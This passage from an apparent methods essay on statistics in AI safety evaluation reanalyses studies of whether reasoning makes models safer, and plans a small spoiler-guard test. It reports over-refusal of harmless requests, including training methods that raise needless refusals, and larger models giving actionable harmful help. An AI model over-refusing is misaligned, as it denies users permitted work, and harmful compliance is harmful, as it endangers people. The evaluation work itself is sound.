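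Technical settings can have a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the same setup that differed in the chat template, the rounding of the model's numbers and minor details of the code. A researcher might have used any of these versions in good faith. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and without a system message it was 47%.

Suppose a researcher takes a baseline of 85% from a paper that used one version, then tests a useless defence with another version and gets 71%. With 100 requests in each condition, the p-value is 1.5%. The defence appears to work, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not help, because the researcher ran only one test.

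### How a summary can enlarge a finding

Suppose the guard reduces spoilers from 6 to 3 in 300 responses. The publisher can say that it "halves spoilers" or that it lowers the rate by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. Both are accurate, but the difference is three responses, and nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about half the time. A relative change is still useful when harm is rare and use is heavy. If the improvement were real, it would prevent 10,000 spoilers per million such requests. Readers can judge the result if they have both rates and both counts.

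Abstracts often report the subgroup with the best result. Suppose the guard has no effect and the true spoiler rate is 20% in all eight genres. The publisher tests each genre on 50 prompts with the guard and 50 without it. In the genre with the largest drop, the measured rate will typically be about 26% without the guard and about 14% with it. The publisher can write in the abstract that the guard cuts spoilers "by up to 44%" without mentioning the other seven genres.

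Authors can also make evidence look stronger by treating several models as independent replications. If the guard lowers the spoiler count on nine of ten chatbots, the coin-toss test gives a p-value of 2%, but the test assumes the ten results are independent. If all ten chatbots derive from the same base model and answer the same 200 prompts, a lucky set of prompts can favour the guard on nearly all of them. Pooling the responses has the same problem. If the chatbots' responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 responses estimate the average spoiler rate about as precisely as 364 independent ones would.

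### A worked case: *Mind the GAP*

*Mind the GAP* (February 2026) followed better practice by planning its comparisons and correcting for their number. It tested six models under three system prompts: one neutral, one with extra safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use. The main outcome was whether a model avoided forbidden actions, such as looking up private patient records. Comparing each pair of prompts for each model gave 18 comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028.

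All 18 comparisons were significant at 0.05, and 16 remained significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0028. The correction changed few results because the effects were large. For example, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions 16% of the time when encouraged to use tools and 73% of the time with the safety instructions. The paper names the two comparisons that missed the corrected threshold, which had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017. It also reports uncorrected p-values for further analyses, such as differences between scenarios, and labels these analyses exploratory.

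Software that blocked forbidden actions did not measurably reduce how often models attempted them. Alongside this result, the paper reports a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points and notes that a smaller effect remains possible. That range assumes a significance threshold of 0.05. With the same roughly 252 responses per group, a threshold of 0.0028 would raise the minimum detectable effect to about 14 to 18 points.

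The study ran each configuration three times, and its test wrongly treated the runs as independent. As a check, the study kept one randomly chosen run per configuration and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Thirteen of the 16 findings held, including the benefit of safety instructions for all six models. The other three were the smallest effects. The check is harsh because it discards two-thirds of the data as well as removing the correlation between runs.

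The paper also reports that blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, with every p-value below 0.04, but the correction did not cover these tests. A p-value just under 0.04 would not pass a Bonferroni correction for even these six tests, which sets the threshold at 0.0083.

### The case against routine correction

The first objection to correcting for multiple comparisons is that it reduces power. An evaluator looking for new problems in 20 harm categories may reasonably worry more about missing one than about a false alarm, which a second test can clear up. Corrections can also be stricter than necessary when all models answer the same prompts. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, only 2.3% of studies on average had at least one false positive after Bonferroni and Holm corrections, and 1.8% did with 20 models, although both methods allow 5%.

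Arawjo therefore recommends the Romano-Wolf method for 30 or more prompts. It resamples the prompts, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together, to estimate how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance. In the simulations, it distinguished the best model from all the others only slightly more often than Bonferroni did (22.8% of the time, compared with 21.0%). Arawjo also advises against it when any model has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome, which is common when harm rates are near zero.

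The second objection is that the choice of which tests to group into a family can be arbitrary. A family could be all the tests in a table, in a paper or run by a laboratory that year. A p-value of 0.004 passes Bonferroni correction in a family of eight tests but fails in a family of 36. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects for a family of eight tests, seven of which remain significant, but acknowledges choosing the family after the results were available. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought* groups its tests by the claim they support, which is easier to defend. Kotawala adds that the evaluator should declare the families before seeing any p-values.

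Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't remove bias. When a judge's errors made two equally safe models look 9.5 points apart, the typical p-value was low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests.

### Plans, fresh data and shrinkage

Preregistration addresses choices that statistical corrections can't account for. The researcher publishes a dated plan before collecting data, which reduces the 64 possible versions to one. But Thomas and colleagues point out that because a language model is always available, a researcher can try versions on it until one works and then register that one. They propose registering the whole analysis and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

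They tried this with two questions whose answers they knew. They asked how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was about half the time. Of the seven configurations that had given a false result on the previous model, six did not give one on the next model, Grok 4.20.

Some of that success may be luck. On the calorie question, a false result meant choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, which random guessing would do about 31% of the time. The method also can't test a claim about one particular model, although an evaluator could use it to choose the judge.

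The evaluator can hold back some of the prompts for a final test. Suppose the publisher has 600 prompts and eight versions of the guard, one of which really lowers spoilers from 20% to 12%. If the publisher picks the best version on 300 prompts and tests only that one on the other 300, the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but its power is at most 77%. Testing all eight versions on all 600 prompts with a Bonferroni correction gives 86% power, so holding back prompts is worse if those eight tests are the only comparisons. Holding back prompts is better if the publisher has also been adjusting the judge and the system prompt, because the held-back prompts protect against those choices too, provided that the publisher fixes them first and uses the held-back prompts only once.

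A hierarchical model treats the effects in different categories as related and pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories,

adjusted effect = average effect + ( τ² / (τ² + SE²) ) × (measured effect − average effect)

Suppose the guard lowers spoilers by 2 points on average and by 12 points in romance novels, with a standard error of 4 points for romance. If τ is 3 points, the fraction is 9/25, and the adjusted effect for romance is 5.6 points. The publisher can still report all eight genres, but the best one stands out less. But τ is hard to estimate with only a few categories.

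Some hierarchical models do not adjust for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes uses a hierarchical model for the questions but estimates each language model's score separately, so the comparisons still need a correction. Among 15 pairs of small open models, five differences were significant without correction and three after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under the hierarchical model, only two of those three remained significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

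Shrinkage also makes real outliers look smaller. If a new model becomes much worse only on requests about chemical weapons, the adjusted figure will understate the change. An evaluator with a particular reason to worry about one category should state in advance that they will test it separately, and then do so.

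## Does reasoning before answering make models safer, once the numbers are checked?

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. They reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than the leading models of the time.

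Beyer and colleagues checked this claim for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public prompt sets in the paper. The table adds 95% intervals for the differences, calculated with the formula for separate prompts.

| Measure | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT requests handled safely, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
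| The same, checked by people | 92% | 90% | 0.38 | −2.5 to 6.5 |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 | −1.1 to 9.1 |

o1 is clearly safer when the automated judge does the grading, but most of its lead disappears with human grades. The judge underrated Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by only 4.5, so about three-quarters of the original gap came from the judge's errors. The lead on harmless questions was not significant either, so these two sets alone don't establish a Pareto improvement.

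The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated-judge and XSTest counts by measuring pixels on a published chart. More importantly, they treated the two models' results as unrelated in their tests, although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 questions and Claude 28. If Claude's 28 included all 18 of o1's, the models differed on only ten questions, all in o1's favour, and the exact coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.2%. If their refusals were unrelated, the p-value stays near 12%. OpenAI's data could therefore contain significant evidence of lower over-refusal, but the two totals don't show how many refusals overlapped.

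A paired test is less likely to make the human-checked result significant. The gap is about six responses, which would be significant only if o1 had done better on every prompt where the two models' results differed.

Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's overall findings sound because OpenAI also tested on larger internal sets, though outside researchers can't rerun those tests. Even a large, undisputed lead wouldn't show that reasoning caused it, since o1 and Claude come from different companies and differ in far more than whether they reason before answering.

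### Three claims under one name

"Reasoning makes models safer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- **Switching:** a given model gives fewer harmful answers when it writes a reasoning trace first.
- **Training:** teaching a model to reason about safety makes it safer than it was before.
- **Memory:** a system that keeps notes between the turns of a conversation is safer than one that only rereads the transcript.

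The book-club publisher could turn on the chatbot's reasoning, train it to recall the no-spoilers rule before replying, or have it keep a note that this reader is on chapter four. The comparison of o1 with Claude is only loosely relevant to these options, and mostly to training.

### Switching reasoning on in the same model

The switching claim is the easiest to test well, because the evaluator can hold the model's weights fixed and change only whether it reasons.

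*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. It used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, for almost 1.4 million answers in total. Four safety classifiers graded only the final answer, without the reasoning trace. A prompt counted as refused if more than half of its 32 answers were refusals.

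Turning reasoning on left the label unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. No model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and Phi-4 Reasoning tended to comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning therefore changed how readily these models complied overall, but did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

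Random sampling can't explain much of this. A prompt that a model refuses half the time may change label by chance, even with 32 answers per setting, but such changes should go in both directions equally often. Majority labels can also hide a real shift, such as a fall in refusals from 45% to 20%. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with refusal rates and reached largely the same conclusion, though Phi-4 was a mild exception.

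Latif and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen3, which has a built-in switch for reasoning. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, sampled one response to each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade it. The share of unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes:

| Qwen3 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% | 5.7 points |
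| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.1 points |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 2.5 points |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points |

Paired tests found significant differences at the three smaller model sizes but not at 8 billion parameters, where the estimated difference was in the same direction. The evidence for an increase therefore depends on the smaller models, and all four results come from one model family and the same benchmarks.

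Some responses had no final answer to grade. Dropping them would bias the comparison if the missing answers would have been unusually safe or unsafe. Latif and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts that had an answer in both modes. The increases were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points, so missing answers do not explain the result.

These unsafe rates cover only harmful requests. The Qwen3 increase could therefore be one side of the trade-off that Ri and colleagues found, in which the same model family complied more with harmful requests but refused fewer harmless ones.

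A third study, *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries, with GPT-4o as the main grader of both reasoning traces and answers. It reports that reasoning made mid-sized models safer but made larger ones more likely to give harmful help that someone could act on. It attributes the result for larger models to their strong tendency to help whatever the request.

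| Test | Prompts and samples | Judge | Text graded | Effect of switching reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless, 32 answers each per setting | Four safety classifiers | Answer | Less refusal in three models, more in one, no gain on both prompt sets |
| Latif and colleagues | Harmful requests from two benchmarks, 1 response each per setting | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Answer (in the figures above) | Unsafe answers up 1.7 to 9.1 points |
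| Gao and colleagues | 1,128 harmful queries | Mainly GPT-4o | Trace and answer | Safer in mid-sized models, more actionable harm in larger ones |

### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Ri and colleagues used the same prompts and graders for all four models, yet GPT-OSS moved in the opposite direction from the other three. If they had tested only GPT-OSS, and only on the harmful prompts, they could have concluded that reasoning makes models safer, while testing only Qwen3 could have led them to the opposite conclusion. Adding ten thousand prompts would have strengthened either mistake, because they would still have tested only one model.

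Training probably explains much of the difference between models. Latif and colleagues compared released versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a starting point. On SORRY-Bench, the starting model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, the finished version trained to reason gave them to 7.6%, and the finished version trained to answer directly gave them to 3.9%. The reasoning version was less safe than the direct one, but the two also differ in training data and objectives. Other versions were trained from the same starting model by reinforcement learning alone. Their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the version trained for a general goal. That 45-point range is about five times the largest effect of the Qwen3 switch.

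The prompts matter as much. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B complied with 11.9% of AdvBench requests and 91.2% of those in FORTRESS, a set of expert-written requests about threats to national security and public safety. Reasoning therefore has little room to reduce harm on AdvBench or to increase it on FORTRESS. Ri and colleagues left AdvBench and similar sets out of their main test because some models already refused nearly everything in them. On their harder prompts, Qwen3 8B complied 86.9% of the time, while Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 20.0% for a compressed version of the same model, also with reasoning on.

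The remaining difference is grading. SafeRBench's overall safety score averages ten measures, including how much of the trace discusses rules or safer alternatives, and whether the model notices harmful intent before proposing something safer. Five of the ten need a trace, so they can't be used to compare a model with reasoning on and off. Another rewards longer responses with longer sentences, so it could favour reasoning even when the responses are no less harmful.

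SafeRBench also rates how practical an answer's instructions are, separately from whether they are ethical. If reasoning makes a large model better at most tasks, it will probably make its harmful instructions better too. A judge that scores only whether the model complied would not record that change. Two studies could then reach different conclusions from the same responses about whether reasoning had made the model less safe.

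### Does the trace change the decision?

The switching claim usually comes with the explanation that a model can use the trace to work out what a request is for. Ri and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at when the decision to refuse or comply becomes predictable.

A simple classifier was trained on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any readable reasoning. On held-out prompts, it predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The first token itself carried almost none of this information, so the signal came from the internal state.

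They also cut traces off at 20% of their length and at later points, then sampled eight final answers from each cut. Even at 20%, the answers agreed about as much as they would if 19 in 20 had the same outcome. The outcome was therefore nearly settled before most of the trace was written.

Reasoning may still be useful even if the outcome can be predicted early. As Ri and colleagues accept, many requests are plainly harmful or plainly innocent, and a model works as intended when it recognises them at once. Even with a balanced accuracy of 88%, the outcome was hard to predict in a good number of cases. Directly comparing reasoning on and off gives better evidence about whether the trace helps, and the predictability results mainly suggest why it helps so little.

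Ri and colleagues also studied sentences where a trace switches between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, for example from "this could hurt someone" to "but the user probably wants it for a novel". These switches appeared in 15% to 34% of traces. They sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches had no significant effect on the share of refusals.

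Some of those swings may have had effects too small to detect. If the refusal rate starts at 50%, a comparison with 100 answers on each side can reliably detect a change of about 20 points but not one of 10. However, roughly three-quarters of the swings happened when at least 95% of the answers already went one way, where a large shift would have been easy to see. Of the swings with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction of the new argument. These models do deliberate usefully, but only rarely.

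### Training a model to reason about safety

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trained its models to reason about particular rules, so a test of ordinary reasoning models can't refute it. The closest independent evidence comes from Ri and colleagues, who applied six published training methods to their four models. Some of these methods train a model on example reasoning traces that assess how harmful a request is, and others reward it for reasoning carefully about risky requests.

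None of the 24 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly shift models along the trade-off between the two. However, requiring a reduction in both is a strict test, because a method that prevented half of all harmful answers but added a single needless refusal would fail it.

A less strict check is to subtract the share of harmless requests the model refuses from the share of harmful requests it refuses. This difference is Youden's J, applied to the model instead of a judge. The table uses rates reported by Ri and colleagues to show the difference for RAPO, a method that rewards a model for matching its safety reasoning to the level of risk.

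| Model | Harmful refused, before and after | Harmless refused, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.1%, 65.3% | 6.0%, 35.0% | 7.1, 30.3 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 29.4%, 82.3% | 21.2%, 49.9% | 8.2, 32.4 points |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 52.7%, 44.6% | 38.5%, 53.4% | 14.2, −8.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.5%, 56.0% | 44.9%, 67.5% | 28.6, −11.5 points |

After RAPO training, Qwen3 and Olmo got much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but they also refused many more harmless requests. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. With thousands of prompts of each kind, differences this large can't be explained by which prompts were sampled.

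The gap is an imperfect measure because it must be small for a model that complies with nearly everything, as Qwen3 did before training. Part of Qwen3's gain may reflect a move away from that extreme. The test prompts may also have favoured RAPO. Its reinforcement-learning stage included 300 examples from the training portion of WildJailbreak, and the same dataset supplied 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful test prompts.

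The poor results on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS may have a technical cause. RAPO was designed around the way Qwen3 marks the start and end of its reasoning, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for the other two formats, though they describe the changes as minimal. Results on the models RAPO was built for are therefore better evidence of whether it works, but the poor results on the other two are discouraging for anyone who wants a method that works on any model.

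Adding safety text during reasoning, without any training, also failed to reduce harmful compliance without increasing over-refusal. One method starts every reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first." On Olmo, it lowered harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. On Phi-4, over-refusal reached 71.9%. Both results would have looked like successes in an evaluation that used only harmful prompts.

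A perfect safety score can also make the evidence for trained reasoning look stronger than it is. Suppose the publisher trains the chatbot to list the ways a reply could spoil a book before writing one, and then finds no spoilers in 100 trials on each of five seeds. If all 500 trials are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the spoiler rate. But suppose the five seeds reran the same 100 prompts, which were ten phrasings of each of ten scenarios. If the within-scenario correlation is 0.5, the effective sample size is only about 20 and the bound is roughly 14%.

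None of this settles the question for the strongest current models. Ri et al. and Latif et al. compared reasoning on and off only in open models with at most 20 billion parameters, and Ri et al. acknowledge that significantly larger models may behave differently. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that reasoning helps its models follow safety rules, but it trained that model for this purpose. The small-model results are a reason not to assume that reasoning has the same benefit without such training.

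### Keeping an inner monologue between turns

The best-supported gain is the one claimed for memory. *MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025) describes a system that reasons about a conversation while the user is reading and typing. After each reply, one call to the language model writes short notes on the user's goals, facts worth remembering and what follows from them. A second call merges these notes with the previous summary into a new one. The system includes the new summary in the model's input for the next reply but never shows it to the user.

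Hsing tested the system on *CURATe*, a benchmark from Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024). A user mentions a serious personal constraint, such as a severe allergy, a phobia or a past trauma. The user then asks some trivia questions, followed by an enthusiastic question about an activity that would be dangerous for them. In some versions, the user also mentions friends or relatives who would love the activity. The benchmark has five such scenarios with 337 dialogues each, and the model passes if it acknowledges the constraint and gives suitable advice.

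Averaged over seven models and five scenarios, the pass rate was 69% without MIRROR and 84% with it. Hsing does not state the number of runs, so I assume one run of 337 dialogues for each combination of model and scenario. For one combination, a rise from 69% to 84% would have a standard error of 3.2 points and be 4.7 standard errors from zero.

Scores rose in 34 of the full experiment's 35 cells. The cells reuse the same constraints and activities, so they aren't fully independent, but the average gain would still be highly significant even if all 35 together carried no more information than one. This result is much clearer than the human-checked comparison of o1 with Claude.

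The headline figure, however, is an improvement of "up to 156%". It comes from the cell with the largest gain, Gemini 1.5 Pro when three other people's wishes conflict with the user's safety. These four cells show how much the effect varies:

| Model and number of people with conflicting wishes | Without MIRROR | With MIRROR | Relative change | Absolute change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
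| Gemini 1.5 Pro, three | 32% | 82% | +156% | +50 points (44 to 56) |
| GPT-4o, three | 50% | 80% | +60% | +30 points (23 to 37) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two | 85% | 87% | +2% | +2 points (−3 to 7) |
| GPT-4o, two | 66% | 64% | −3% | −2 points (−9 to 5) |

Gemini's 50-point gain is impressive even without the relative figure of 156%, but the median gain over the 35 cells is 13 points. The relative figure is so large partly because Gemini started so low. A model that starts at 85% could not improve by 156%.

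The low starting score seems genuine. Alberts and colleagues had earlier tested Gemini 1.5 Pro three times on the same scenario and found an average pass rate of 31.9%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. That is close to the starting score here, so the 50-point gain is unlikely to be the result of an unlucky run or a badly configured baseline.

Hsing suggests that GPT-4o's decline with two people may reflect a conflict between that model and MIRROR's extra reasoning. But the drop was only 2 points in 337 dialogues, and chance alone would often produce a drop that size. GPT-4o with MIRROR also did 16 points better with three conflicting people than with two, which is stranger because three should be harder. That gap is too large to be chance if the dialogues are independent. One possible cause is a fault that affected many dialogues in a run. Hsing did observe that when a call to the model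 failed during note-taking, the error corrupted the summary and all later replies in that conversation.

### What the judge saw and what it missed

The standard judge for CURATe is Llama 3.1 405B. It is given only the user's constraint, the final question and the model's reply, so MIRROR's private notes could not directly affect its verdicts. Two of the benchmark's creators checked the judge by grading what appear to be about 50 responses each without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the judge every time and the other 96% of the time. In both disagreements, the judge passed a reply that the person failed.

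That check used replies from ordinary models, not from MIRROR. If the judge wrongly passed 4% of MIRROR's replies and made no mistakes on the others, the average gain would shrink from 15 points to about 11. The judge would have to be much less accurate than the check suggests for the gain to disappear.

A bigger limitation is that every CURATe dialogue contains a real danger, so the benchmark doesn't penalize needless warnings, the equivalent of over-refusal. A system could mention the user's allergy in every reply, even when it was irrelevant, without losing points. MIRROR's summaries could plausibly make a model give more of these warnings in ordinary conversation.

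### Is it the reasoning or the reminder?

MIRROR also uses more computation than the model alone, with two extra calls per turn that can each produce up to 3,000 tokens. Comparing the two therefore shows that MIRROR as a whole helps, but not that the improvement comes from its particular design rather than the extra computation.

A set of 337 dialogues is also much less useful for comparing the full system with one of its parts, such as the memory notes alone. If one part reached 81% and the full system 84%, an evaluator would need about 2,500 separate dialogues for each to detect the difference reliably. With 337, the difference would have to be about 9 points, unless testing both on the same dialogues helped a great deal.

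Alberts and colleagues had already tried a much simpler change, adding one sentence to the user's final question in the scenario with two conflicting people. They asked the model to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints. The average pass rate over six models rose from 47.8% to 94.6%. A general instruction to be helpful and harmless raised it only to 51.5%.

In the same scenario, MIRROR raised the average of its seven models from 74% to 84%. The two experiments used different models, so they do not prove that the sentence works better than MIRROR. Even so, the results make the sentence the obvious control, and an evaluator could test it on all seven models for very little money.

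The added sentence has an unfair advantage because it appears alongside the dangerous question and names exactly what the judge will check for. Real users who forget to mention their allergy again will not add it. A developer could put a similar sentence in the system prompt, but Alberts and colleagues doubt that one general instruction would be enough in longer conversations, where the relevant facts are scattered and less obvious.

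These models could usually give safe advice once something directed their attention to the constraint, so their main difficulty was using a fact they had already been given. Reasoning ability alone did not remove that difficulty. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 85.5% over the five scenarios, while Llama 3.1 405B, which answered without a separate reasoning stage, averaged 88.4%. We can't confidently rank the two models on this difference, because it is small, the scenarios use the same 337 cases, and Llama was also the judge. But like the other models, o1-preview did worse when other people's wishes conflicted with the user's safety.

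## How should a small safety evaluation be designed and reported?

When the book-club publisher first turned on reasoning, spoilers fell from 24 to 16 in 200 responses. That difference is too small to show that reasoning helped. The plan below for a better test uses illustrative numbers, but its steps also apply to a study of dangerous requests.

### The question and the prompts

The publisher first writes down the estimand, which is how much switching on reasoning changes the share of final answers that reveal an ending. It applies to one version of the chatbot, at the temperature readers use, with one attempt per request. An answer counts as a spoiler if human labellers following a written rule say it is one. The judge is only a cheaper way to estimate their labels.

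The publisher next sets the smallest difference that matters. Reasoning makes replies slower and more expensive, so the publisher decides to use it only if it lowers the spoiler rate by at least 4 percentage points, from 12% to 8% or less.

Suppose that on 7% of prompts the chatbot fails only without reasoning, and on 3% it fails only with reasoning, so the two settings give different results on 10% of prompts. The paired formula then gives about 490 prompts for 80% power. The publisher uses 600 to allow for grading errors, and tests both settings on the same prompts.

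The publisher draws these requests at random from readers' messages, keeping one per novel so that the results are close to independent. An obscure novel therefore counts as much as a bestseller. Random selection is unusual in language-model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks and found that only 17% chose any of their items at random.

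One response per prompt is enough here. A second would reduce the noise but double the number of flagged answers for people to read. If random word choice causes half the variance in the paired differences, one response per prompt gives the same power as two for the same number of human labels.

The publisher also adds 400 harmless questions to check for over-refusal. About 310 questions are enough to rule out a rise of 4 percentage points or more in the refusal rate if the settings give different results on 8% of them, so 400 leaves some margin.

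### A control for the extra computation

If the chatbot gives fewer spoilers, the cause may be its reasoning about the no-spoilers rule or the extra computation alone. The publisher therefore adds a control setting in which the chatbot writes notes of about the same length on the style of its reply before answering. The instructions for these notes don't mention spoilers.

The control is imperfect because the chatbot may think about spoilers anyway, and irrelevant notes may distract it. The publisher should report how long the notes are and how many mention the rule. The control helps explain why spoilers fall, but the publisher doesn't need it to show that they do.

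### Grading without knowing the setting

Software strips out the reasoning traces and notes, gives each answer a random code and shuffles the answers from all three settings together. The judge and the human labellers see only the request and the final answer, and the labellers don't see the judge's verdict. At the end, the labellers guess which setting produced each of 50 answers. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the style of the answers reveals the setting, and it may be influencing the judge too.

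People read every answer that the judge flags, plus 250 randomly chosen answers per setting that it passed. The corrected harm rate for each setting is then

harm rate = (share flagged × share of flagged answers that are spoilers) + (share passed × share of sampled passed answers that are spoilers)

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, people will read about 660 answers for the main comparison, and the study will have about 81% power. Without a judge, people would have to read about 980 answers for similar power, so the judge saves only about a third of the reading.

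### The plan and its cost

The publisher tunes the judge's instructions on 50 other requests and then publishes a dated plan. The main test compares the corrected spoiler rates with reasoning on and off, at the two-sided 5% level. The publisher tests reasoning against the control only if that result is significant. This fixed order limits the chance of a false positive in either test to 5% without a correction for multiple testing. The plan also specifies what happens when the chatbot runs out of tokens before giving an answer.

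*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. That would leave the publisher only 130 to 195 of its 650 requests for the main test. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

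With 1,000 prompts in three settings, the study needs 3,000 chatbot responses, 3,000 judge calls and roughly 1,350 human labels, including 200 from a second person to measure disagreement. At 200 labels an afternoon, the human labeling takes about seven afternoons.

If money is short, the publisher should cut the control first, which saves a third of the calls and more than a quarter of the labels. It should keep the harmless questions, because they are the only check on over-refusal. Reading fewer of the passed answers is a poor way to save, because reading 100 per setting instead of 250 lowers the power from 81% to about 63%. A team with a very small budget could do without the judge and have people read both answers to 300 prompts, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points.

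### Three possible results

In the guidance, preregistration includes drafting the results report before testing begins, so the publisher can write a conclusion for each likely outcome in advance. Each pair below gives the figure for reasoning off first.

| | Clear effect | Inconclusive | Changed by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, of 600 | 91 and 55 | 91 and 80 | 91 and 57 |
| Spoilers among flagged answers | 65 and 26 | 65 and 53 | 65 and 42 |
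| Spoilers among 250 passed answers | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 9 |
| Corrected spoiler rate | 11.9% and 4.7% | 11.9% and 9.9% | 11.9% and 10.3% |
| Fall in points, with 95% interval | 7.2 (4.5 to 9.8) | 2.0 (−0.8 to 4.8) | 1.6 (−1.5 to 4.7) |

With reasoning off, the 65 flagged spoilers are 10.83% of the 600 answers. The judge passed 509 answers, and 3 in 250 of those sampled were spoilers. Applying that rate to all 509 adds 1.02 percentage points, for a total of 11.85%. The intervals are approximate because they are based on very few missed spoilers and on the assumption that the settings still disagree on 10% of prompts.

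In the clear case, the whole interval lies above the 4 points that the publisher set in advance. Suppose refusals of harmless questions also rose only from 36 to 40 out of 400, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is 3.3 points. The publisher can then write: "On requests like these, switching on reasoning lowered this chatbot's spoiler rate by about 7 points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.8), without raising refusals of harmless questions by 4 points or more." To credit the drop to reasoning about spoilers, the publisher would also need to find a significantly lower spoiler rate than in the control.

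The inconclusive interval contains both zero and 4 points, so reasoning may do nothing or may lower the spoiler rate enough to justify the cost. An accurate report would say, "We could not tell whether reasoning lowers the spoiler rate; our results fit anything from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 4.8." It would be wrong to write that reasoning makes no difference. If the interval had run from −1 to 3 points, the publisher could have said that any benefit is probably too small to justify the cost.

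In the last column, which uses the judge's labels alone, the spoiler rate falls from 15.2% to 9.5%, with a p-value of about 0.3% even without pairing. But the judge caught about 91% of the spoilers with reasoning off and only 68% with reasoning on, perhaps because the reasoning chatbot apologises before naming the murderer. The publisher should write: "The automated judge's labels showed a large fall in spoilers, but most of it disappeared when people checked the answers, and we can't say whether reasoning helps." The plan made the corrected rate the main result, so the publisher can't choose the more flattering figure afterwards.

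### One model for prompts, samples and judges

The calculation above handles the prompts and the grading in separate steps. A hierarchical model can estimate everything together, which is useful when a study has several responses per prompt, several topics or several judges. For the book-club study, it could start from

log-odds of a spoiler = overall level + effect of reasoning + difficulty of this prompt + this prompt's own reaction to reasoning

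The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so the terms can be added. The model assumes that the prompts' difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. A prompt that produced spoilers in two out of two tries therefore gets an estimated spoiler rate between 100% and the average for all prompts. The publisher would need repeated responses to at least some prompts to separate a prompt's own effect from luck.

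*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework and free software for such models. Its statistical models group repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains, subdomains within domains, and all of these within the language models being compared. In one example, four language models made 11,650 attempts at 165 tool-use tasks. On most tasks, a language model either always passed or always failed, so a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data much better than one that did not. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, and o1's on all but the hardest tasks.

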